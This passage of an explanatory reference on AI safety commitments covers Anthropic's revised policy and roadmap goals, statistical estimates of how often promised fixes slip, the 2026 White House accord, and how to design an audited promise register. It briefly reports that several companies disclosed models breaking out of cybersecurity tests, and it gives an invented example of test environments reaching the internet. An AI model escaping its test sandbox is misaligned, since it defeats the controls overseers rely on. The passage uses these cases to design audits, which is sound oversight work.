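| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | No commitment to pause |
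| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A similar case, recommended to the whole industry |
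| Reporting on risk | Mainly documents for individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

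Anthropic mainly argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

A footnote to the old pledge allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

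GovAI's two authors disliked the new policy at first, largely because of the pause, but later came to see it more positively. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the new reports. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

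Both sides could be right about the policy's merits. In a record of promises, the pause pledge still counts as withdrawn, even if its replacement turns out to be more useful. The pledge had no due date, so it can't count toward a rate of late promises.

Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with California's law. According to Model Republic, that document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the law does not enforce Anthropic's most detailed promises.

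### Anthropic's dated goals

The roadmap Anthropic published with its new policy is the best public record of an AI company's promises with target dates. Anthropic hopes publishing its goals will push its departments to work together on them.

The table combines Anthropic's archive of former goals with the current roadmap by Anthropic (2026), which shows the position on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target | Change | Outcome |
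|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March |
| Set a new data-retention goal or announce that there won't be one | 11 May 2026 | None | Announced on 5 May that there wouldn't be one |
| Secure-environment project, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Listed as completed 30 September |
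| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None | Listed as completed 30 September |
| Keep models in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Wording changed 10 July | Retired 19 October, partly done |
| Build a world-class internal red-teaming method | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
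| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None recorded | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None recorded | Open |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added 19 October | Open |

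The table leaves out one smaller promise, to decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing Phase 1. Anthropic reported its next steps on 19 October, 19 days after Phase 1 ended, but didn't say when it had decided on them.

The first target date has passed for seven of the goals. These don't include the red-teaming goal, which Anthropic finished 87 days early. Counting it would bias the result toward success, because a goal that isn't due yet can be met early but can't yet be missed.

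Two of the seven clearly slipped: Phase 1 of the secure-environment project, and the goal on the Constitution, which sets out the principles that Anthropic's Claude models should follow. Another two are uncertain because Anthropic reported that it had finished the policy proposals "by" 8 July and chosen the security projects "by" 2 April. It may have met both deadlines and updated the page afterwards, or it may have finished the proposals a week late and chosen the projects a day late.

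The rate also depends on which target date you use.

| Measured against | Clear slips | Clear and possible slips |
|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 2 of 7 (29%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Current dates | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Moving one date halves the number of clear slips. Neither rate reliably predicts how Anthropic will do in future, because both are based on only seven goals over eight months.

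The goals also vary a lot in difficulty. For three of the seven, Anthropic only had to write an internal report, announce a decision or choose some projects, and it finished all three on time or within a day. Of the four larger goals, two clearly slipped, one may have been a week late and one was on time.

Anthropic said it delayed Phase 1 to move people to the company-wide security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. That may well have been a good decision, and Anthropic announced it before the deadline. In May, it also wrote that it doubted isolated computer networks would be practical within the next one to two years. But by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future, so the delay doesn't seem to have ended the project.

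Anthropic's goal for its Constitution is harder to judge because it had several parts. The company kept the public version up to date, tested its models against it, and made more use of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). But it stopped the routine checks of its training data and didn't test its own arguments for the models' safety as extensively as it had intended.

The result was partly the reverse of what Anthropic had predicted. It had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability work, which it delivered, and "high confidence" in the rest of its alignment assessments, which seem to include the tests that fell short.

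In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for this goal. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of an internal update, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the updated version, which could be much later. Anthropic described this as a clarification. The new rule is sensible, since an update affects users only once they have a model trained on it, but it also gives the company more time.

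Even a careful archive can contain mistakes. Until 29 July, the main roadmap gave the new date for Phase 1 as 15 September. Anthropic corrected it to 30 September and noted the correction in its public list of changes. Anyone who had copied the wrong date would have recorded the project as 15 days late.

The larger weakness is that Anthropic assesses itself, as it did with the red-teaming test. GovAI describes the company as "grading its own homework". Anthropic also redacts parts of the public version. All full-time employees can see the full version, which makes a false claim riskier, but outsiders have to trust the company's account. An outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, but GovAI doesn't mention any such check on the roadmap's goals.

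Few of Anthropic's rivals publish enough dated goals for anyone to calculate a similar rate. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident, for example, has no dates, so it can't be counted as late. Anthropic's missed dates therefore don't establish that it is less reliable than its rivals.

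## Estimating how often promised fixes slip

Organisations miss the original date for roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the safety fixes they promise, and never deliver roughly 10 to 25 per cent. Both ranges are this reference's estimates, not published figures. They apply when the organisation sets its own date and someone outside it checks from time to time. Organisations can do much better under stricter arrangements.

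### Choosing what to count

Estimating how often fixes slip requires choosing one kind of event to count. The main candidates are missing the original date, being unfinished after a year, and never being delivered. A fix that was due in three months and takes six is late, but it is finished within the year. A two-year project that is on schedule is unfinished after a year but hasn't slipped. The one-year measure helps show how long people remain exposed to a danger, but it reflects the size of the job more than the reliability of the promise.

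Nobody can observe that a promised fix will never be made, so in practice "never" means that the organisation has formally dropped the promise or that the work is still undone after a long wait, such as five years.

### Finding comparable promises

Planners of large construction projects face a similar problem because their schedules tend to be too optimistic. One remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts from how similar projects turned out instead of the details of the new plan. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's version of the method, in which the planner chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the spread of their results, and judges where the new project belongs in that spread.

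The British finance ministry requires this method for forecasts of cost, duration and benefits, but the transport department uses it only for costs (Park, 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*). GAO does something similar to estimate how much money its open recommendations could save, running simulations based on past recommendations and reporting a range. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, notes continuing doubts about the forecasting method's validity and where it applies.

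An estimate based on a single comparison depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. State agencies in Colorado had implemented 94 per cent of the audit recommendations they agreed to over five years, while the city of Portland, Oregon, had implemented 49 per cent of those it received.

### Correcting for how the records were made

Part of that gap comes from how the two offices count. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report* (2025) gives agencies a one-year grace period, during which it generally counts a new recommendation as implemented. The Portland City Auditor (2025) counts only completed work as implemented, and its 204 recommendations include recent ones.

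Leaving out unfinished work can distort a rate even more. The Queensland Audit Office's *2025 status of Auditor-General's recommendations* (2025) examined 107 recommendations that Australian state and local bodies had completed and found that 22 of them (21 per cent) were late. Another 36 were overdue and still open. Including those gives:

(22 + 36) ÷ (107 + 36) = 58 ÷ 143 = 41 per cent

Even 41 per cent is probably too low. The auditors follow up once a year and count a recommendation as timely if it is complete when they first ask after the due date, so a fix could be many months late and still count as timely. The bodies also assessed their own progress. The calculation covers only promises with a date, and the Queensland auditors had a time frame for only 168 of 683 recommendations.

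Self-reported completion rates also need correcting. Australia's national audit office examined 14 recommendations to the health department and found five only partly implemented, although the department's tracking system listed them as closed. The US tax agency had wrongly closed two of the 20 items its watchdog tested. If one in ten of Colorado's completed items were also wrongly closed, the undelivered share would rise from 6 to 15 per cent (1 − 0.94 × 0.9).

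### Promises that are still open

Average repair times have the same weakness as Queensland's 21 per cent. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied security flaws in programs that connect AI models to outside tools. The flaws that developers fixed took an average of 37 days to repair. The unfixed flaws had already been open for an average of 92 days, so 37 days underestimates how long a typical flaw lasts.

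Counting every open promise as a failure would be unfair in the other direction, because some are only a few weeks old. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen, avoids both errors. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) uses it on software flaws and defines unfinished, or "right-censored", cases as those where the event hadn't happened by the end of the study.

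The usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Each time someone completes a promise, you multiply the share still open by

1 − d ÷ n

where *d* is the number completed at that age and *n* is the number that were still open and under observation just before.

In an invented example, a company promised ten safety fixes. It completed five, after 2, 3, 7, 9 and 15 months. The other five are still open, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 20 months after the company promised them.

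| Age in months | What happened | Under observation just before | Calculation | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One completed | 10 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | One completed | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 | 80% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Records end for three open promises | 8 | No change | 80% |
| 7 | One completed | 5 | 0.80 × 4/5 | 64% |
| 9 | One completed | 4 | 0.64 × 3/4 | 48% |
| 10 | Record ends for one open promise | 3 | No change | 48% |
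| 15 | One completed | 2 | 0.48 × 1/2 | 24% |
| 20 | Record ends for one open promise | 1 | No change | 24% |

The four-month-old promise counts for the four months it was observed, then leaves the calculation. From the curve, the estimated share completed within a year is 52 per cent. Dropping the open promises would give four out of five, or 80 per cent, and treating them all as failures would give four out of ten, or 40 per cent. The median wait, the age at which the curve first reaches 50 per cent or less, is nine months, compared with seven among the completed promises alone.

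This works only if recent promises are much like older ones. It also goes wrong if you treat a withdrawn promise as still unfinished, because that assumes the company would have completed it at the same pace as the rest. If the company had withdrawn the ten-month-old promise, it should stay in the count as undelivered. The calculation at 15 months would then be 0.48 × 2/3, and the share undelivered would be 32 per cent instead of 24. With so few promises, a single case can change the end of the curve substantially.

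To measure lateness, the overseer also needs each promise's original due date, because a curve of waiting times alone doesn't show whether a fix was late or only slow.

### GAO's 77 per cent as a yearly chance

Agencies had implemented 77 per cent of GAO's fiscal 2020 recommendations five years later, which leaves 23 per cent. If each open recommendation had the same chance *p* of completion every year, then:

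(1 − p)⁵ = 0.23

p = 1 − 0.23^(1/5) = about 0.25

The median wait is the time it takes for half to remain:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.745 = about 2.4 years

A constant rate predicts 69 per cent completion after four years, close to the 70 per cent that GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives for the same recommendations. But two data points from late in the process are little guide to the first three years, or to what happens after the fifth.

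Older figures from GAO (2008) cover more of the process. They show how many of GAO's recommendations the Defense Department had implemented by October 2008, grouped by the fiscal year in which GAO made them.

| Years since the end of that fiscal year | Constant-rate prediction | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 44% | 30% |
| 3 | 59% | 47% |
| 4 | 69% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% |
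| 6 | 83% | 83% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |

The department was slow to implement recommendations at first, had implemented many more by the fourth year, and then seems to have stopped. Its median wait was a little over three years, not 2.4. Each row covers different recommendations, so some of the jump in the fourth year could be chance. GAO also used to calculate its implementation rate at four years, which may have encouraged its staff to settle old cases by then.

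The flat end is harder to explain away. GAO had closed between 11 and 16 per cent of the recommendations in each of the four oldest groups as not implemented, whereas under a constant rate agencies would eventually finish everything. Queensland's records show a similar pattern. In the latest year, public bodies reported completing about half of the outstanding recommendations from 2018–19 to 2022–23 (119 of 245), but only two of the 25 older ones.

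Companies also slow down as they work through their software flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies, which fixed half of their flaws within 100 days and three-quarters within 392 days. If they had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 100 days, they would have reached three-quarters in 200 days. The easy fixes come first, and the remaining flaws are harder to fix or matter less to the people responsible for them.

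With the start and end dates of every recommendation, we could estimate a survival curve without assuming a rate. If those dates aren't available, repeated counts of the same groups would help. GAO (2009) reported on the Defense Department again a year later, so comparing the two reports should show how much each group's count changed.

A single range for the share of fixes unfinished after a year would be of little use, because across these records it would have to run from about a quarter, for software flaws, to 88 per cent, for the Defense Department's recommendations.

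### Late against the original date

Two more records help with this range, because they count work that was finished late.

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for security flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix each one and then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready. In figures updated to July 2025, the makers had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero counts both groups as meeting the deadline, which gives 97 per cent, but 15 per cent of the flaws were not fixed within the original 90 days.

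*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* followed 17 approved uses of cancer drugs in the United States for which the makers still owed clinical studies. By December 2018, the makers had met all their obligations on time for five uses and late for eight. They were behind schedule on two and still on schedule for the other two. Excluding the two still on schedule, 10 of 15 were late.

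| Record | Late | Total due | Share | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS security plans | 453 | 3,592 | 13% | Too low, because it omits fixes finished late |
| Flaws reported by Project Zero | 298 | 1,927 | 15% | Low for ordinary promises, because an outsider enforced the date |
| Drug studies FDA required in 2018 | 75 | 270 | 28% | Too low, because it omits studies finished late |
| Anthropic's dated goals | 2 to 4 | 7 | 29–57% | Very few cases |
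| Queensland recommendations | 58 | 143 | 41% | Probably too low, because of yearly checks |
| Seoul safety frameworks | 7 | 16 | 44% | Few cases, all with the same deadline |
| US cancer drug approvals | 10 | 15 | 67% | High for single promises, because one late study makes the whole approval late |

The estimate of 30 to 60 per cent is based mostly on the middle of this table. The cancer figure also depends on recruiting patients, which few other fixes require.

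The range is wide partly because the promises vary from installing a software update to running a clinical trial. Better data would narrow it, but even with perfect records, easy and difficult work would slip at very different rates.

### Never delivered

The Defense Department's four oldest groups of recommendations are a good starting point for an estimate. After four to seven years, the department had not implemented 18 per cent of the 1,662 recommendations in those groups. Among the drug studies that were open in 2007, 28 per cent either ended with the company released from its obligation or were still unfinished after seventeen years.

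Software makers do better here too. Schoen (2022) reports on 376 flaws that Project Zero found between 2019 and 2021. The makers declined to fix 14 and had left eight unfixed past the deadline. Excluding three flaws that weren't due yet, 22 of 373, or 6 per cent, went unfixed, though the makers may have fixed some of the eight later.

The estimate of 10 to 25 per cent allows for errors in both directions. The government figures are too high as a measure of broken promises because they include refused recommendations and sensible cancellations. Self-reported figures are too low because some items are wrongly marked as closed, as the correction to Colorado's rate shows. Even 25 per cent could be too low for organisations that nobody checks.

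### Do the ranges apply to AI companies?

There are good reasons to expect AI companies to deliver fixes on time more often than government agencies. They have far more money for each problem, they can change their software in days, and they don't need a new regulation or an act of Congress to do it. The main recipients of Project Zero's reports include Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, so its record comes from companies much like AI companies.

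But the same record suggests that money and engineering skill aren't enough. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software makers choose their own timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The makers were already rich and technically skilled, so the deadline and the publicity probably caused much of the improvement. Some of it may also have come from putting off other work, since Project Zero acknowledges that certain companies prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

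AI safety promises mostly resemble the older arrangement. The company writes the promise, chooses the date and often judges the result, while competition gives it a reason to assign staff to the next model instead. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the White House commitments. Some of the promised work is research, such as finding a reliable test for a dangerous ability, and no amount of money guarantees an answer by a given date.

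Corporate climate targets are a useful comparison because companies also write those themselves. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, examined 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. Of these, 88 failed and another 320 stopped reporting on the target, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met it. The failure rate is 12 per cent among companies that reported a result, but it would be 39 per cent if all those that stopped reporting had also failed. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and investors hardly reacted, while new targets got plenty of favourable attention. An AI company could likewise be rewarded for promising a fix and face little penalty for dropping it.

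A reasonable starting estimate is that 30 to 60 per cent of an AI company's dated promises will slip. The rate is likely to be below that range for a well-defined software fix with an outside deadline, perhaps near Project Zero's 15 per cent, and near the top for an ambitious goal that the company sets and grades itself. The Seoul and Anthropic results fall within the range, but they don't independently confirm it because it was partly based on them.

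The estimated range for promises that are never delivered is less certain. Four leading companies have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and six of the 16 Seoul signatories had published no framework ten months after the deadline. A figure of 25 per cent may well be too low for broad pledges without a date.

### When several companies share a deadline

Even a high success rate for each company can make it unlikely that a whole group will finish on time. Suppose six companies promise the same safeguard by the same date, and each has an 80 per cent chance of meeting it. If their results are independent, the chance that all six are on time is:

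0.8⁶ = 0.26, or 26 per cent

On average, about five of the six will deliver, but an overseer who needs all six has only about a one in four chance of getting them. At the 40 to 70 per cent on-time rate implied by the estimate above, that chance falls to between 0.4 and 12 per cent.

Companies' results are rarely independent, because they may all be waiting for the same technical standard or short of the same specialists. In Queensland, 12 of the 22 recommendations completed late came from a single audit report on managing infrastructure contracts.

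Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the standard arrives on time, in which case each company has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the deadline. If the standard is late, each company's chance falls to 20 per cent. Each one still has an 80 per cent chance overall:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

But the chance that all six are on time more than doubles:

0.8 × 0.95⁶ + 0.2 × 0.20⁶ = 0.59, or 59 per cent

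The chance that all six are late rises far more, from about one in 16,000 to one in 19. That matters if the companies' safeguards are meant to back each other up.

Competition for a scarce resource can have the opposite effect. If all six need a test from the same evaluator, and the evaluator can complete only five tests before the deadline, the chance that all six finish on time is zero, however reliable each company is.

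## Writing safety promises and keeping a register of them

An overseer can track a safety promise if two people reading it would agree, on the due date, whether the company has kept it. Many promises from AI companies fail that test, including several that six of them made to the White House in 2026. The wording is easy to fix when a company makes the promise and very hard to fix once a dispute has started. A register keeps the original wording and date on record, even if the plan later changes.

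### What a promise must contain

A promise that an overseer can track has eight parts:

- Deliverable: what will exist or work on the due date. "Improve monitoring" is too vague, while "monitor every training run" can be checked.
- Scope: the models, systems and teams it covers. xAI and its critics disagreed about a precise limit on dishonesty because the framework didn't settle whether it applied to coding models.
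- Owner: one named post, with the staff and authority to do the work. The tax agency's officials were responsible for security plans that they didn't always have the power to carry out.
- Date: a calendar day, or an event that the overseer will hear about.
- Acceptance test: the result that will count as success, chosen before the work starts.
- Evidence: what the owner will show, and to whom.
- Interim safeguard: what limits the danger until the fix is ready. If there isn't one, the promise should say so and name the person who accepted the risk.
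- Rule for changes: who can alter the date or wording, and what stays on record.

A low-risk fix may need only a deliverable, an owner, a date and some evidence. If staff had to fill in all eight parts for every small fix, they would have too much paperwork and would soon start copying answers from one entry to the next.

Promises about research need different wording, because nobody can guarantee a discovery by a given date. A company can instead promise to run particular experiments and report the results by a set date, even if they are disappointing.

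Precise wording can also lead a company to deliver exactly what it promised after a better solution has appeared, or to do what the promise literally says without achieving its purpose. Stating the purpose in one sentence helps, because it gives the overseer a basis for accepting a different fix that works as well.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

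The accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House published five, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Due date | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for building the technical controls |
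| 31 January 2027 | Adopt the company's own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates are an improvement because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. The roadmaps should also contain further dates, and each belongs in a register as a new promise.

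But most of the substance is still undecided. The companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord gives the auditor the narrower job of assessing whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A firm could do either job without doing the other. Neither text specifies which models the auditor will examine or what access it will have. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

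The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards. An auditor could therefore start work with nothing to measure the controls against. Each company also appears free to decide how demanding its "minimum" is. The promise about the board is even weaker, because a committee that plans a January meeting and postpones it until June has arguably still "aimed" to meet.

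In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) worries that the accord doesn't ensure assessors are independent. It doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but the accord does leave these questions open.

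The loose wording can be reasonably defended, because six competitors and a government can agree on two pages much faster than on twenty, and the companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But each company could still publish its own detailed version without waiting for the other five.

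### Rewriting one of the accord's promises

The table shows the promise to hire an auditor, rewritten so that an overseer could check it. The rewritten version is for an invented company and covers only the risk that models will break out of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents in 2026.

| Part | Published wording | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with an auditor and obtain its report |
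| Scope | "Model safety" | The controls that stop models reaching outside computer systems, in every cybersecurity test from 1 February to 30 April 2027 |
| Independence | "Independent", with no definition | The auditor has never designed, run or advised on these controls, and gets less than 5 per cent of its revenue from the company |
| Access | Not stated | Network settings, complete test logs and the staff who ran the tests, plus permission to run its own tests |
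| Owner | The company | The head of security |
| Date | 31 December to hire, none to finish | Contract by 31 December 2026, report by 30 June 2027 |
| Acceptance test | Not stated | The report covers every test in scope and gives a verdict on each control |
| Evidence | Not stated | The full report goes to the board committee, and the auditor publishes its own summary by 31 July 2027 |
| Interim safeguard | Not stated | Until the report arrives, a second engineer checks the network connection before each test |
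| Changes | Not stated | The board committee must approve them, and the original text stays public |

Suppose the company signs a contract on 30 December with the firm that designed its controls. The firm will review written policies, but not any tests, and report in 2028. Readers of the published wording could disagree about whether the company had kept its promise. Under the rewritten version, the company has clearly failed on independence, scope and date.

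The company promises only to get an audit, so it would keep the promise in full even if the report delivered on 20 June were damning. The findings would go into the register as new entries. If only a favourable report counted as success, the company would have a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

The wording still involves some judgement. The 5 per cent limit is arbitrary, and people could disagree over whether a free hour of advice in 2024 counts as advising on the controls. An easy way to find such problems is to give two people who didn't help write the draft five or six invented outcomes, and ask them separately which ones would keep the promise. The wording needs more work wherever they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, and the researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had some too.

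### What goes in the register

A register is a list of every finding and the promise made in response to it. It can be a spreadsheet, as long as nobody can overwrite the important fields.

The example below shows how the same invented company's register entry would look on 1 November 2027. The auditor has found that some of the company's 40 test environments, the closed-off systems where it runs cybersecurity tests, can connect to the internet.

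| Field | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2027-014 | Yes |
| Finding | Some cybersecurity test environments can reach the internet | Yes, without naming them |
| Found by, and when | External auditor, 12 April 2027 | Yes |
| Risk | High | Yes |
| Original promise | Block outside connections from all 40 test environments | Yes |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure | Yes |
| Original due date | 30 June 2027 | Yes |
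| Current due date | 30 September 2027 | Yes |
| Acceptance test | The auditor tries for a week and can't reach an outside server from any of the 40 | Yes, without the methods |
| Interim safeguard | No tests in the affected environments since 13 April | Yes |
| Change log | 9 June: board committee extended the date by 92 days because network equipment arrived late | Yes |
| Evidence | Network settings and engineers' test results, submitted 28 September | No |
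| Status | Evidence submitted, auditor has not yet judged it | Yes |
| Days past original date | 124 | Yes |

Of the 124 days, 90 are the company's delay in finishing past the original date, and 34 are the time since then, in which the auditor hasn't tested the result. If the auditor accepts the work, the company will have delivered 90 days late against the original date and two days early against the current one. The record should show both results, and the company shouldn't be blamed for the auditor's 34 days.

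Once a promise's original wording and original due date have been entered, nobody should be able to change them, including the person who runs the register. If either contains a typing error, the error stays and the correction goes in the change log.

Someone outside the owner's team should set the risk rank, based on the harm that could result if the fix is never made. The rank should not drop when an interim safeguard is put in place, because a lower rank would loosen the rules for extending the deadline, and the temporary safeguard could then become permanent. A change of rank should go in the log like any other change.

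The register should also group late promises by days past the original date, for example 1–30, 31–90, 91–365 and more than 365, with a separate count for each risk rank. An average can hide the oldest cases. At the US Medicare agency, some overdue recommendations were more than five years late and needed a different kind of attention from those a few weeks late.

Companies have good reason to keep some details private, since a description of an unfixed weakness can help an attacker, but they can rarely justify hiding that a finding exists, how serious it is or when the fix is due. Where even the subject is sensitive, the public version can show a numbered entry with only its risk, dates and status. The public totals then include every promise, and readers can see how many entries are partly hidden.

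The entry should give the company's legal name, so that the register shows which company is responsible if the promise passes from one to another. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX.

### Status codes at the Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and issues recommendations to regulators, companies and others. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the agency tracks each recommendation until closing it, which usually takes several years, and the public can search the results.

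The NTSB's status codes are a good model for tracking AI safety promises. The definitions in the table come from its *Status Explanation*, which has 16 codes. The four codes for recommendations replaced by a newer one share a row.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | NTSB has issued the recommendation and is waiting for a reply |
| Open, response received | A reply has come, but the board members haven't approved the staff's assessment |
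| Open, acceptable response | The planned action would comply, once complete |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | A different plan would achieve the same objective |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, or NTSB thinks it is acting too slowly |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than NTSB had in mind |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what NTSB recommended |
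| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective in another way |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient won't change its position, or missed the time goals |
| Closed, no response received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient had a good reason to reject the recommendation, or already complied |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken it |
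| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation includes what is still needed |

A list that marks promises only as open or closed would lose most of this detail. In July 2019, NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements. The list had started that February with 267 open recommendations, according to ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*. Recipients had carried out six of the eight: four as recommended, one by an alternative route and one with more than NTSB had asked for. NTSB closed the seventh as unacceptable and the eighth because a newer recommendation, which was still open, had replaced it. An open/closed list would make all eight look like successes.

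The eighth case also shows how a register can understate a promise's age. The numbers of the old recommendation (R-04-007) and its replacement (R-19-001) date them to 2004 and 2019. Anyone who measures age from the new entry will miss the previous 15 years. When one promise replaces another, the new entry should keep the date of the first promise.

By January 2007, NTSB had issued more than 12,100 recommendations in 40 years. Recipients had implemented 82 per cent and 989 were still open, AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reported. The rest can be estimated:

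12,100 − (0.82 × 12,100) − 989 = about 1,190, or 10 per cent

The NTSB had closed about one in ten recommendations without implementation, some because the recipient refused and others because the recommendation was obsolete or replaced. Recipients had implemented 82 per cent of all recommendations, or 89 per cent of the closed ones. These are not cohort rates, because the total combines recommendations from 1967 with ones only weeks old. They also don't show how many were late. The database can be searched by the dates of the accident, the recommendation and its closure, but not by the date the recipient promised to finish.

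The weakest label is "acceptable response", which describes a plan. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a list from the federal regulator for pipelines and hazardous cargo, includes a January 2008 recommendation on lithium batteries that is still open and labelled "acceptable response". The regulator may have had good reasons for the delay, but a reader who saw the status without the date would think all was well.

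The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, is stricter. It calls a planned action acceptable only if the recipient also supplies a written timetable, and it treats 270 days without a response as unacceptable. An AI register should copy both requirements, though 270 days is far too long to wait for an answer about a dangerous model.

Sixteen codes would be too many for most AI companies. Two fields could serve the same purpose, one for the stage of the work (planned, under way, submitted or closed) and one for the overseer's verdict (acceptable, unacceptable or not yet judged). A closed entry would also need a reason, such as "done", "refused" or "replaced".

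### Rules for extensions

Some deadlines should move, because a supplier may fail or a more dangerous problem may need the same engineers. If an overseer never allows extensions, companies will learn to set distant deadlines or make no promises at all.

An owner who wants more time should ask before the due date. An owner who asks afterwards can still get a new date, but the register records that the deadline was missed without notice, which is a worse sign than a delay the owner saw coming. Fourteen days' notice is a reasonable minimum, except for problems that arise in the last two weeks.

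A request to move a deadline should give the reason, the work finished so far and the new date. Sorting the reasons into a few types, such as a technical obstacle, a late supplier, staff moved to other work or a larger task than expected, helps an overseer see patterns across requests. An overseer can't conclude much from one request that cites staff moves, but if half of a company's requests cite them, the company probably isn't putting enough people on safety work.

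An interim safeguard should be working before anyone extends the deadline for a promised fix. If the danger is high and no safeguard is possible, the company should either stop the risky activity or have a senior person accept the risk in writing. Without this rule, an extension exposes people to the danger for longer and requires nothing of the company.

The level of approval should rise with the risk and with each request:

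| Risk | First request | Second request | Third and later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Owner's manager | Head of safety | Board committee |
| Medium | Head of safety | Board committee | Board committee, after hearing the auditor's view |
| High | Board committee | Board committee, after hearing the auditor's view | Full board, with the reasons published |

The owner of a promise should never approve their own extension, and silence shouldn't count as approval. Limiting each extension of a high-risk promise to 90 days would prevent someone from getting a year's delay with a single request.

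The main objection to these rules is that they penalise honesty. A company that publishes its dates and explains its delays will have a longer list of slips than one that publishes nothing, as Anthropic's roadmap shows. The best answer is for companies to report separately how many promises they delivered by the original date, how many by an extended date with notice, and how many they missed without warning. A company with many extensions and almost no unannounced misses may be ambitious and well run, but an overseer couldn't tell that from a single total of slips.

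### Who should keep it

The company has to keep some kind of register because its staff need one to do the work. The company knows the most and can update entries the same day. But it can also rewrite them, and it has an obvious interest in how they look.

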